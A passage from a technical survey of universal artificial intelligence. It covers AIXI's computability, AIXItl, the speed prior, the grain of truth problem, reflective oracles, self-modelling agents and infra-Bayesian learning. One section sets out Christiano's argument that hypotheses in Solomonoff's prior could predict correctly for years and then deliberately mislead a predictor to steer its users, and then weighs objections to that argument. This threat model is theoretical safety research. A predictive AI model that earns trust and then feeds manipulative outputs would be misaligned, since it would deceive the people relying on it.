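| AIXI within epsilon, counting all rewards | limit computable, not computable for some universal machines |
| AIXI within epsilon, original definition | limit computable with a halting oracle; not without one, for some machines |
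| Exact AIXI, counting all rewards | limit computable with a halting oracle |
| Exact AIXI, original definition | limit computable with a stronger oracle; not without any oracle, for some machines |

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it. A version of AIXI that acts within epsilon of optimal meets this standard if it counts all rewards, and they also constructed a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Limit computability is still far from enough for a practical algorithm. The program would approach the right action if it ran long enough, but an agent that has to act now can't determine whether its current answer is good.

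### AIXItl and the speed prior

Hutter proposed AIXItl as a computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps. Every program has to output an action and an estimate of its own future value. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length for ones showing that a program never overestimates its value. Each time it acts, it runs all the programs with such a proof and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

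There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of at most l bits, so each decision takes time of order t × 2^l. If l is 100, which is only enough bits for about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and t is a million, each decision takes about 10^36 operations. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action.

Leike found a further problem with the proofs. Suppose the formal system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. He describes a universal machine that searches for a contradiction in these axioms while running any program. If it finds one, it outputs a value higher than any possible one. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one and behaves normally. But proving that a program never overestimates its value would require proving that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot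 prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore has no program to follow, because none can be proved to meet its requirement. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and would rather put a time limit on the limit-computable approximation, which at least converges to AIXI as the limit rises.

A different approach is to change the weights. A speed prior divides each program's weight by its running time, so a program that takes twice as long loses as much weight as one that is a bit longer. The result is computable. For environments whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, the predictor's expected excess mistakes over n steps are at most of order

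log n + √(E × log n)

where E is again the number of mistakes that a predictor with full knowledge would make. The bound now grows slowly with time, whereas Solomonoff's constant term does not. MC-AIXI-CTW makes a much larger cut to the class by keeping only context trees.

### Hypotheses that predict well and then mislead

A class of all programs contains some that match the true sequence for a long time and then diverge from it. If p is the shortest program for the true sequence, "run p until step n, then print the opposite bit" needs only about K(n) more bits, and K(n) can be small even when n is very large, as with 2^1000. Leike notes that the probability M assigns to the next bit therefore approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. These programs do little harm, because each is longer than p and so has less weight.

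Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some misleading programs may outweigh those that keep predicting correctly. A short program could simulate a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. They might work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and that their own universe is one of its hypotheses. If they could control their program's output, they could reproduce some predictor's data correctly for years, then output whatever bits would lead the predictor's users to act as the beings wish. Solomonoff's prior does not depend on running time, so the size of the simulation does not reduce the program's weight.

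The honest program has to specify our laws of physics and the location of the predictor's data in our universe. Specifying the location might take many bits. The beings' program may be able to leave it out, because the beings can work out for themselves which predictors are worth influencing. The argument depends on which program is shorter, and nobody has calculated either length.

The mistake bound still holds. Suppose the misleading programs have a total weight of 1/2^900, the honest program has 1/2^1000, and all other programs that fit the data are negligible. Each mistake by the weighted vote removes at least half of the total weight, so the misleading programs can cause about 100 mistakes before they lose their majority, which is few for a predictor that runs for years. But the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do. If an agent acts on the predictions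 and its environment contains a trap, one mistake may do permanent harm.

Another reply is to have the predictor request the true answer whenever its highest-weighted hypotheses make different predictions. This works if the honest program is among them. In the example, the honest program has 2^100 times less weight than the competing programs, so the predictor would have to compare an immense number of unlikely hypotheses and might have to request the answer very often.

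A speed prior weakens the argument, since a program that simulates a whole universe for 2^200 steps loses 200 bits of weight. But a program that correctly simulates our own physics also loses weight, so the penalty may not favour it over the first.

The argument also depends on the beings caring about distant predictors, identifying the right data and agreeing on what to output, but different groups might work against each other. The argument shows that a bound on the number of errors is not enough to make such a rich class safe to use. It is much less certain that misleading programs dominate Solomonoff's prior.

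### Does AIXI assume a computable world?

AIXI's class contains only computable environments. In their essay for MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant argue that the assumption behind this is only that every possible algorithm is computable, not that the world is. The mixture's loss is at most K × ln 2 above that of any computable predictor, whether or not that predictor is true. AIXI therefore predicts about as well as the best computable method even if the world is not computable.

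Leike gives an example where this is enough. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability that no program can compute. None of the hypotheses is exactly true, and Solomonoff's prior never converges to the correct probabilities for all events in the infinite future. Its forecasts of the next flip still succeed, because the class contains coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to the true bias.

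The reply does not extend to actions. Both optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant point to require realizability. If the environment is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior, AIXI earns the highest expected reward, but this is little more than the definition of AIXI. The result for Thompson sampling requires the true environment to be in the class. As the example with the false Morse code messages showed, a Bayes-optimal agent can keep accepting losses for rewards that never come when the true environment is outside its class.

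Their main concern is that AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it is far larger than any of them, whereas a real agent is part of the world it has to learn about. They are less concerned that physics might be uncomputable. The difficulty already appears in AIXI's own hypothesis class. Because AIXI is not computable, an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not among its hypotheses, and none of the guarantees for computable environments applies when two AIXI agents interact.

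## Agents whose class includes agents like themselves

When two AIXI agents meet, neither has a true hypothesis about the other, even though each considers every computable environment. Enlarging the class may not help, because an agent generally needs a more complicated policy to make full use of a larger class, and a second agent of the same kind will then have a more complicated policy too.

### Matching pennies

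In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails in every round. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each policy is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) gives each player three hypotheses about the other: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin flip in every round. Suppose the three have equal weight and both players open with heads. Each player's weight on "always heads" then rises to 2/3, the weight on the coin flip stays at 1/3, and the weight on "always tails" drops to zero. Both now expect heads with probability 5/6, so player 1 shows heads again and player 2 shows tails.

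Player 1 has seen heads and then tails, which rules out every hypothesis except the fair coin. Against a fair coin every action is equally good, so player 1 has no reason to stop showing heads. Player 2 keeps showing tails and wins every round from then on. Player 1 may see tails a thousand times in a row and still believe that player 2 is flipping a fair coin.

Both players chose a best response to their beliefs, but neither response is in the class. Player 1 repeats whatever player 2 showed in the first round, and player 2 does the opposite of what player 1 showed. Adding these two policies to the class doesn't solve the problem, because a player responding optimally to the larger class has to work out which of five policies the opponent is following, and this takes an even more complicated policy.

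The class of all computable policies has the same defect. Every deterministic, computable policy has a computable opponent that, much like Belot's evil twin, runs a copy of the policy and always shows the side that makes the policy lose. A deterministic policy that learns to beat every computable opponent is therefore not computable, so it lies outside the class.

### The grain of truth problem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever, each knowing its own rewards and seeing the others' actions. The players' beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive prior weight to the policies that the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if this holds and each player plays a best response to its beliefs, the players eventually predict each other accurately. Their play also comes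 to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than epsilon by switching policy.

A small class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. For every step t, it contains the policy that cooperates until step t or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. It also contains the version that never defects first. After any defection, a player expects the other to defect forever, so its own best response is to defect forever. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and the class contains a policy for each choice. Two such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

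Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this example fails if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Suppose a player defects because it expects the other to defect, but the other cooperates. The player may now suspect that it faces tit for tat. With the earlier rewards of 3 each for cooperation and 1 each for defection, a patient player would accept 0 in the next round to restore cooperation. But the enlarged class does not contain a policy that defects once and then cooperates again.

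The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal responses to itself. A class with only the equilibrium policies of one game trivially qualifies, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to each member.

### Impossibility results

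Nachbar showed that for many repeated games, including matching pennies, no class of policies can have all of these properties:

- a player with a suitable prior over the class learns to predict any opponent in it,
- the class contains a best response to that prior,
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as exchanging the players' roles or swapping heads and tails,
- for every policy that acts at random, the class also contains a deterministic policy that always takes an action the random one might have taken.

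To see why, take any deterministic policy s for player 1 in matching pennies. Another policy, s′, computes what s will show next and shows the opposite. If player 1 follows s against s′, it earns 0 in every round, although it could average 1/2 by flipping a coin. So s can be a best response only if player 1 is so confident it won't meet s′ that it would never learn to predict s′. But s′ is s with the two actions swapped, so the third property puts it in player 2's class. Player 1 therefore either can't learn to predict s′ or has no reason to follow s.

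The argument also applies to policies that act at random. If a random policy is a best response, so is every deterministic policy that always takes an action the random policy might have taken. By the fourth property, at least one of these deterministic policies is in the class. No deterministic policy in the class can be a best response, so the random policy can't be one either. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to weaker conditions on the class.

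Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each reward. A Bayesian player has a reason to randomize only if two actions have exactly the same expected value. The random amounts make the probability of such a tie zero, so the players act deterministically. In matching pennies, a player who could predict a deterministic opponent would win every round, so the two players can't both predict each other and both play best responses.

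### Reflective oracles

Two programs that each simulate the other before acting will never act, because the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replaced the simulation with an oracle that programs can ask about each other and about themselves. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a number p between 0 and 1. T may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. The question is whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

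- if T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers yes,
- if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, it answers no,
- in any other case it may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

The third rule prevents a paradox. Suppose T asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, T would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and q would be 0. The only consistent value is q = 1/2. T then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer at random.

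The third rule also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. In Fallenstein and colleagues' version, it switches from yes to no at a single point in between, say 0.4. Other programs can then treat T as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. They can find the switching point without running T by asking about p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty questions locate it to within a millionth.

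Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one oracle satisfies these rules for all questions at once. In a single round of matching pennies, its answers produce the Nash equilibrium. Player 1's program shows heads if the oracle says that player 2's program is more likely than not to show heads. Player 2's program shows tails if it gets the same answer about player 1's. If player 2 were more likely to show heads, player 1 would certainly show heads, and player 2 would then certainly show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that player 2 is more likely to show tails leads to a similar contradiction, so player 2 must show heads with probability exactly 1/2. The same reasoning applies to player 1. Each program treats its opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, which was Fallenstein and colleagues' main aim.

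### Why the class contains its own best responses

Let the class contain every policy that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can follow. It includes all computable policies, because a program doesn't have to use the oracle. It also includes Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the class itself, which one can show in four steps.

- One can list all the programs, and the oracle gives each of them definite probabilities even if it sometimes runs forever. The class is therefore countable, and a prior can give every policy a positive weight.
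- If the weights are computable and sum to 1, a program can approximate the weighted average of all these policies as closely as it likes by asking the oracle about them one by one. The Bayesian mixture is therefore in the class too, whereas Solomonoff's mixture over computable environments is not computable.
- A program can approximate the value of each action against this mixture, because discounted rewards in the far future make almost no difference.
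- The program then has to choose the action with the higher value. Approximation alone isn't enough for this because, as with AIXI, the two values may be equal.

The oracle solves the last problem. Suppose the actions are A and B and their values V(A) and V(B) lie between 0 and 1. The player's program refers the oracle to a second program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle answers yes, so the player takes A. If B is better, the oracle answers no. In a tie it may give either answer, but then both actions are optimal. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it is on the list.

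Leike and colleagues' class contains all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over that same class, including priors that weight programs by simplicity. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) judged that the earlier paper had not fully proved that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to this class, and supplied a proof. In any computable repeated game with known rewards, Bayesian players with a prior over the whole class will, with probability 1, reach a time after which their play closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. In matching pennies, the players come to show heads and tails at random, although they aren't designed to randomize. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when the two actions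 are tied.

### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

The players in that theorem know the rules of their game. If they have to learn the rules too, Bayes-optimality may not be enough, even when the true environment is in the class. A player may consider some action too risky to try and so never find out that it was wrong about the risk, like the agent that never left the first of six squares.

Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses. Their class contains every environment that a program with the oracle can generate. For each player, the game and its opponents form a single environment, which is in the class because the opponents' Thompson sampling is itself a program with the oracle. A player need not know at the start that it has opponents. In any computable game, and for any epsilon above zero, the probability that a player's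 policy is within epsilon of a best response tends to 1.

Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a program can approximate them to any chosen accuracy, because Thompson sampling has to draw a hypothesis. Solomonoff's weights don't meet this condition because a program can only approximate them from below, so a draw might never finish. A Bayes-optimal player can still use such weights, because it only needs a mixture that gives every policy a positive weight.

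The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect are in equilibrium, although they each earn 1 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. Like other guarantees of asymptotic optimality, the theorem does not rule out a player falling into a trap, and it gives no rate of convergence.

### How the solution avoids the impossibility results

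The class lacks the fourth of Nachbar's properties. It contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle about what program number t on the list is likely to do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class has a number on this list, and at the step with that number it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes. So no deterministic policy in the class can always take an action that the contrary policy might have taken. Nachbar defended this property on the grounds that a random policy is more complicated than a deterministic one derived from it. In this class, however, the derived policy may not exist, because no program can determine for certain whether the oracle's answer is random.

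Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the rewards must be computable, and the random amounts in their argument generally aren't. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can assign probabilities to programs that never finish in more than one way. These probabilities affect the players' mixtures, so they can make two values exactly equal. This answer is valid, but it shows how much the result depends on exact ties. Foster and Young's theorem still holds if the rewards contain the kind of noise they describe.

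### What "limit computable" promises

The original proof that reflective oracles exist didn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that converges to one. At level k, it takes the first k questions on a list and considers tables that assign each question a probability of yes, in multiples of 1/2^k. It runs the programs in these questions for k steps and rejects any table that the results contradict. It then extends a surviving table to level k + 1. At level 10, each of the ten questions has 1,025 possible values, so there are about 10^30 possible tables.

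If agents use this procedure instead of the oracle, their policies become limit computable. As with the limit-computable approximations to AIXI, an agent that must act by a deadline can't tell whether its current answer is close to correct. Leike and colleagues also show that a reflective oracle is not computable, and that programs can't use it to determine whether other programs halt, because its random answers hide too much information.

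*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle is limit computable. This is a stronger result than anyone has shown for standard AIXI, where a limit-computable program is only known to come within epsilon of the agent's choices.

All players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they treat unfinished programs differently. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. They find it hard to justify the assumption that independent agents share one, although they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. This requirement seems a more serious limitation than the missing speed, because the proof that each player is in the other's class depends on it.

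### Self-AIXI's assumption about itself

Because Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, it needs two hypothesis classes, one of environments and one of policies it might follow. Catt and colleagues prove that it eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they don't establish how quickly, and their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the policy class. They note that a missing environment can be added to its class by giving it some weight and reducing the weights of the others, and they suggest doing the same for policies. This is harder than it looks, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on the weighted average of the policies in the class. Adding the policy changes that average, which may in turn change the policy.

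Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct classes that meet the assumption. The classes consist of the environments and policies that programs with access to the oracle can compute. Self-AIXI's policy is in the policy class for the same reason that Bayes-optimal policies are.

The proof also requires Self-AIXI to be "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the gap between its value and the optimal value under its own beliefs. The expected shortfall after the worst possible next action must be less than about 1/gamma times the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes. With gamma = 0.99, the worst action can make the expected shortfall only about 1% larger than the chosen action does. The condition is stricter for more patient agents. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it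 for any pair of classes. Convergence is known to fail under some priors, which is a reason to doubt that the condition holds generally.

### Agents that predict the whole universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a single class whose hypotheses are universes, each describing the agent's own actions and everything else together. The class contains all computable universes, and reflective oracles extend it to universes that contain agents of the same kind. The paper proves that the agent's class includes the true universe, and that several such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately a best response to its own beliefs.

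These agents can behave differently from Bayesian players who treat their own policy as separate from the world. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same rewards as before, and thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability 0.8. If it cooperates, it expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it defects, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. It therefore cooperates, as it would for any probability above 2/3. A conventional player would defect, because it would reason that its choice can't affect the other's and that defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does.

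The paper argues that Solomonoff's weights lead naturally to beliefs of this kind. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Universes with similar agents therefore start with far more weight.

Decision theorists have long disputed whether cooperation is rational here. Evidential decision theorists count what an action indicates about the world as a reason to take it, while causal decision theorists count only its effects. The convergence theorem doesn't settle the dispute. Under the theorem, agents can also keep false beliefs about their similarity, because an agent that always cooperates never observes what the others do when it defects.

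Wyeth and Hutter studied what happens if an agent predicts its own actions without a reflective oracle. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's prior for the whole sequence of actions and observations. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in that prior's hypothesis class, so the class doesn't include the agent itself. In a simple environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, ordinary AIXI learns the rule quickly, because it doesn't have to explain the actions and its total logarithmic loss on the rewards stays below a fixed bound. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's loss on the rewards grows without bound.

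The failure comes partly from the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to the sequence ending. If the agent rescales its predictions so that they sum to 1, its forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The result doesn't establish how fast they converge, and whether it extends to stochastic environments is an open question. The sequences that cause the failure are worst cases that an adversary might choose, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce one.

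They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to agents that are part of the world they reason about. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would reason about improving itself.

### Can an agent contain a model of itself?

A stronger version of Demski and Garrabrant's concern about agents smaller than their world is that no agent can have a complete model of a world that includes it. Such a model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, a model of that model, and so on. If each copy takes as much room as the original, they can't all fit.

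This is correct if the model is a table. An agent with 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 different states, so it has no room for a list of what it does in each one. But a program can be far shorter than a table of its behaviour, and a program can contain a full description of itself. A program that prints its own text is called a quine. The same trick works in English:

Write this phrase, then repeat it in quotation marks: "Write this phrase, then repeat it in quotation marks:"

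Anyone who follows the instruction produces the whole line again. The line uses the same words once as an instruction and once as text, so it doesn't need a copy of itself inside the copy. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that any program can obtain its own text in a similar way and then compute with it. The program T in the oracle paradox does this to query the oracle about itself. So does the program that Wyeth and colleagues use to build a mixture from Solomonoff-style weights. This second program queries the oracle for its own probabilities but never runs itself.

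The rest of the world may also have a short description. The rules of the Game of Life take only a few lines, although its grid can contain any computer. So even a large world may have a description short enough for an agent to store.

However, an agent can have a description without being able to work out what it implies. If an agent simulates itself exactly to find its next action, the simulated agent has to run the same simulation, and neither ever acts. No other method of exact prediction can work for every agent either, because an agent could consult the prediction and do something else. Reflective oracles avoid this by giving probabilities instead of certain answers, but no computer can implement one exactly.

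An agent can also learn about itself without simulating itself exactly. The context-tree version of Self-AIXI, for example, treats its past actions as data and predicts the next ones as it would any other sequence. This self-model may be wrong but still good enough to improve the agent's choices. Using credal sets as hypotheses is another way to avoid exact simulation, because a credal set can leave some of the agent's world undescribed.

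The argument from size shows that an agent can't store a table of its own behaviour, and the argument from simulation shows that it can't always calculate its next action in advance. Neither argument rules out a hypothesis class that includes the agent itself, and the constructions with reflective oracles prove that such classes exist. However, these constructions don't limit the agents' computation. They don't provide a true hypothesis about an equally powerful opponent for an agent with fixed memory and a fixed time per step, or a bound on that agent's errors while it learns.

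## Infra-Bayesian agents: hypotheses that describe part of the world

An agent with limited memory and time may be unable to describe its world completely, especially if the world contains other agents as capable as itself, but it may still be able to describe part of it correctly. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe some things and leave the rest unspecified. The class can then be small enough to use and still contain a true hypothesis. However, the agent has to prepare for the worst case its hypotheses allow, which can make it do much worse than it could have if the world is more favorable than that.

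### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Suppose under some hypothesis, action X produces observation 1 with a probability between 17% and 31%, and action Y makes observations 2 and 3 equally probable. Many distributions satisfy these conditions, and the agent assigns no weights to them. At each step the environment may follow any of them, and which one it follows may depend on the whole history. An ordinary environment is the special case in which every set has one member. A law that predicts only some features corresponds to the set of all distributions that agree with its predictions.

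The agent judges a policy by the worst case:

value of P under H = the minimum, over all environments e that H allows, of P's value in e

It then chooses the policy with the highest such value, a rule called maximin. Convexity means the set includes every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture's expected reward lies between those of its components.

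*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. One bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and another pays $100 if it is black. A Bayesian's values for the two bets must add up to $100. In experiments, people usually value the two bets equally, but less than the same bets on an urn they know is half red. A maximin agent can do the same. If its credal set contains every probability of red from 40% to 60%, it values each bet at $40.

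If the agent may pick one of the two bets for free, it does better by tossing a coin to choose. The agent then has an even chance of holding the winning bet whatever the ball's colour, so its expected reward is $50. Unlike a Bayesian in a fixed environment, a maximin agent sometimes needs to randomize.

### A bet that looks fair

The worst case matters most when something in the environment can predict the agent. Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, a very good predictor, knows the answers and how the agent would bet on each question. It asks the agent one of the two questions. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

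Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the right answer. He gives each answer a probability of one half, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet and accepts. But Omega asks him a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only one time in four, so his true expected payoff is

1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

Over 100 bets he expects to win $5 and loses $47.50 on average.

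Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. She agrees that the four combinations are equally probable but leaves open how Omega chooses its question, so her credal set contains every rule it could use. If she plans to answer yes to both questions, then under one of these rules Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever it can. Her worst case is the same loss of 47.5 cents, and every other fixed pair of bets has a similar worst case. Declining is worth 0 under every rule, so she declines.

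A Bayesian could also decline if his hypothesis class included a questioner who chooses questions according to his bets. He would need to give that hypothesis enough weight and specify how the questioner chooses, which Ingrid can leave open. The example depends on Omega predicting every bet. If Ingrid could choose her bets by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question it asked, and should accept.

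### Regret and learnability

An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a class of these hypotheses. A hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within its credal sets, so several can be true at once. For example, if a lever pays half the time, "it pays at least 30% of the time" and "it pays at least 40% of the time" are both true.

The regret of a policy P under a hypothesis H is

(the highest value of any policy under H) − (P's value under H)

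where both values are worst cases. A class of these hypotheses is learnable in the same sense as a class of environments, but with this regret in place of the ordinary one. Appel and Kosoy point out that low regret under every hypothesis gives the agent roughly the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees, or more. A detailed true hypothesis therefore improves the guarantee, even if vaguer ones are also true.

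Bandits with credal sets are always learnable if there are finitely many actions. The agent can mostly take the action with the highest average reward so far, and try the others at a slowly falling rate. If a true hypothesis guarantees an expected reward of c from action A, the average reward from A will eventually be at least about c. An adversary can make another action look better for a while, but the agent switches once that action's average falls below A's. Classes with finitely many hidden states are also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does within the hypothesis. Traps still make learning impossible, because two ordinary environments with opposite traps are also two infra-Bayesian hypotheses.

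This kind of regret rules out some of the failures that ordinary regret permits. The learner described earlier takes the worse action, B, for as long as the observations read 010101..., and still has low regret in every bandit. If we add the hypothesis that any observations may follow, the learner has high regret under it, because always taking A guarantees a reward of 1 per step, while the learner earns nothing in its worst case, the alternating sequence. A learner with low regret under this hypothesis can't have this flaw.

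The protection is weaker if observations also affect the reward. Suppose an observation of 0 pays 10 more than an observation of 1, and the observations follow the square-free pattern, with a 0 at about 39% of positions. A learner that always takes B on this pattern earns about 3.9 per step. If any sequence of observations is possible, the worst case is a string of 1s, so the best guarantee is 1 per step. The learner earns more than that, so its mistake doesn't count as regret.

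A more detailed hypothesis, that every position divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0, can rule out the mistake. It is true because no number divisible by 4 or 9 is square-free. These are a third of all positions, so an agent that knows about them can guarantee 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3 per step, by always taking A. The flawed learner earns 0.4 less per step, so it has high regret. The hypothesis needs only a cycle of 36 states, although no environment with finitely many states produces the full pattern. A hypothesis that covered only the multiples of 4 would guarantee 3.5, which is too little to exclude the flaw, so the class has to account for enough of the good observations, though not necessarily all of them.

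Bayesian predictors can sometimes learn partial patterns too. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that a normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor learns that every second bit is 0, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. They left open whether it also succeeds when each of those bits has an 80% probability of being 0. With credal sets, the designer can state either pattern as a hypothesis and leave the other bits unspecified.

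### Why the update keeps rewards from branches that did not happen

After an observation, a Bayesian agent can ignore the outcomes that didn't occur, but a maximin agent that did so could abandon a good plan halfway through.

Suppose a face-down card is red or black, and the agent has no probability for either. It tosses a fair coin. On tails, it receives $10 if the card is red. On heads, it can either take $4 or make a bet that pays $10 if the card is black. Before the toss, planning to bet gives an expected $5 whatever the colour. Planning to take the $4 gives an expected $7 if the card is red but only $2 if it is black, so the maximin plan is to bet.

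Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, it takes the sure $4, because the bet is worth nothing in the worst case. But it had earlier rejected this plan, and it has learned nothing about the card since.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids the reversal by keeping a record of the tails branch. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each member of the set carries a scale and an offset. The agent judges a plan under that member by

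offset + scale × expected reward from now on

When an observation arrives, the agent multiplies each member's scale by the probability that member gave the observation, and adds to its offset the expected reward from the branches the observation ruled out. In the example, both scales become 1/2. The offset is $5 for a red card, since tails would have paid $10, and $0 for a black one. The bet is then worth $5 under either colour, and the sure payment is worth $7 under red and $2 under black, as before the toss. The agent also rescales all these totals in the same way after each update, which doesn't change their order.

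If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every plan and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several members, the agent's choice after heads depends on what it would have received after tails. The agent needs this dependence to keep to a plan that it chose for its worst-case value.

### Imprecise bandits

Learnability alone doesn't limit how long learning takes. Kosoy proved a bound for bandits in which each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set over outcomes. An outcome may include more than the reward. In each round, an adversary sees the agent's action and can pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action.

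One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but they divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Another road crosses the roads to both places, and its traffic has a fixed average. A hypothesis gives values for these two unknown numbers, and its credal set contains every traffic distribution that agrees with them. An ordinary bandit doesn't fit, because the division of trips keeps changing. The standard methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many actions don't fit either, because they need the reward to vary regularly with the action, and drivers might suddenly change their routes when a red light gets slightly longer.

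Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and

- finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward,
- repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially,
- removes the hypotheses that don't fit this average, and starts again.

The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what happens under it. Optimism works for the same reason it does with a finite list of environments, except that guaranteed rewards replace predicted ones.

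The bound applies when each hypothesis restricts the expected outcome by linear equations. Over T rounds the regret is at most of order

(R/s) × d² × k^(5/6) × √T

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. Here d is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and k is the number of equations per action. The number of actions doesn't appear and may be infinite, because the agent only uses actions that are best under some hypothesis. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a square root of k, with a logarithmic factor, can replace k^(5/6).

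The other two parameters, s and R, describe the geometry of the class. The equations define a flat surface, and the credal set is the part of it that lies among the possible outcomes. s, which is at most 1, is a kind of sine of the angle at which this surface meets the boundary of the possible outcomes. If they meet at a small angle, s is small, and a tiny error in the equations can move the credal set a long way. R is like a condition number, which measures how unevenly a calculation magnifies errors. It is large when some changes to a hypothesis affect its equations far more than others do. The data may then hardly reveal an important difference between hypotheses.

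The geometry of many natural classes causes no problems. For example, s is 1 when each hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, or of one event given another, and at least 1/10 when each hypothesis fixes the probabilities of ten events that can occur in any combination.

To see whether the parameters are necessary, Kosoy looked for classes that no algorithm can learn quickly.

- Ordinary linear bandits, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, are a special case. A known lower bound for them implies that regret must grow at least in proportion to d. Her own bound grows with d², so it isn't tight.
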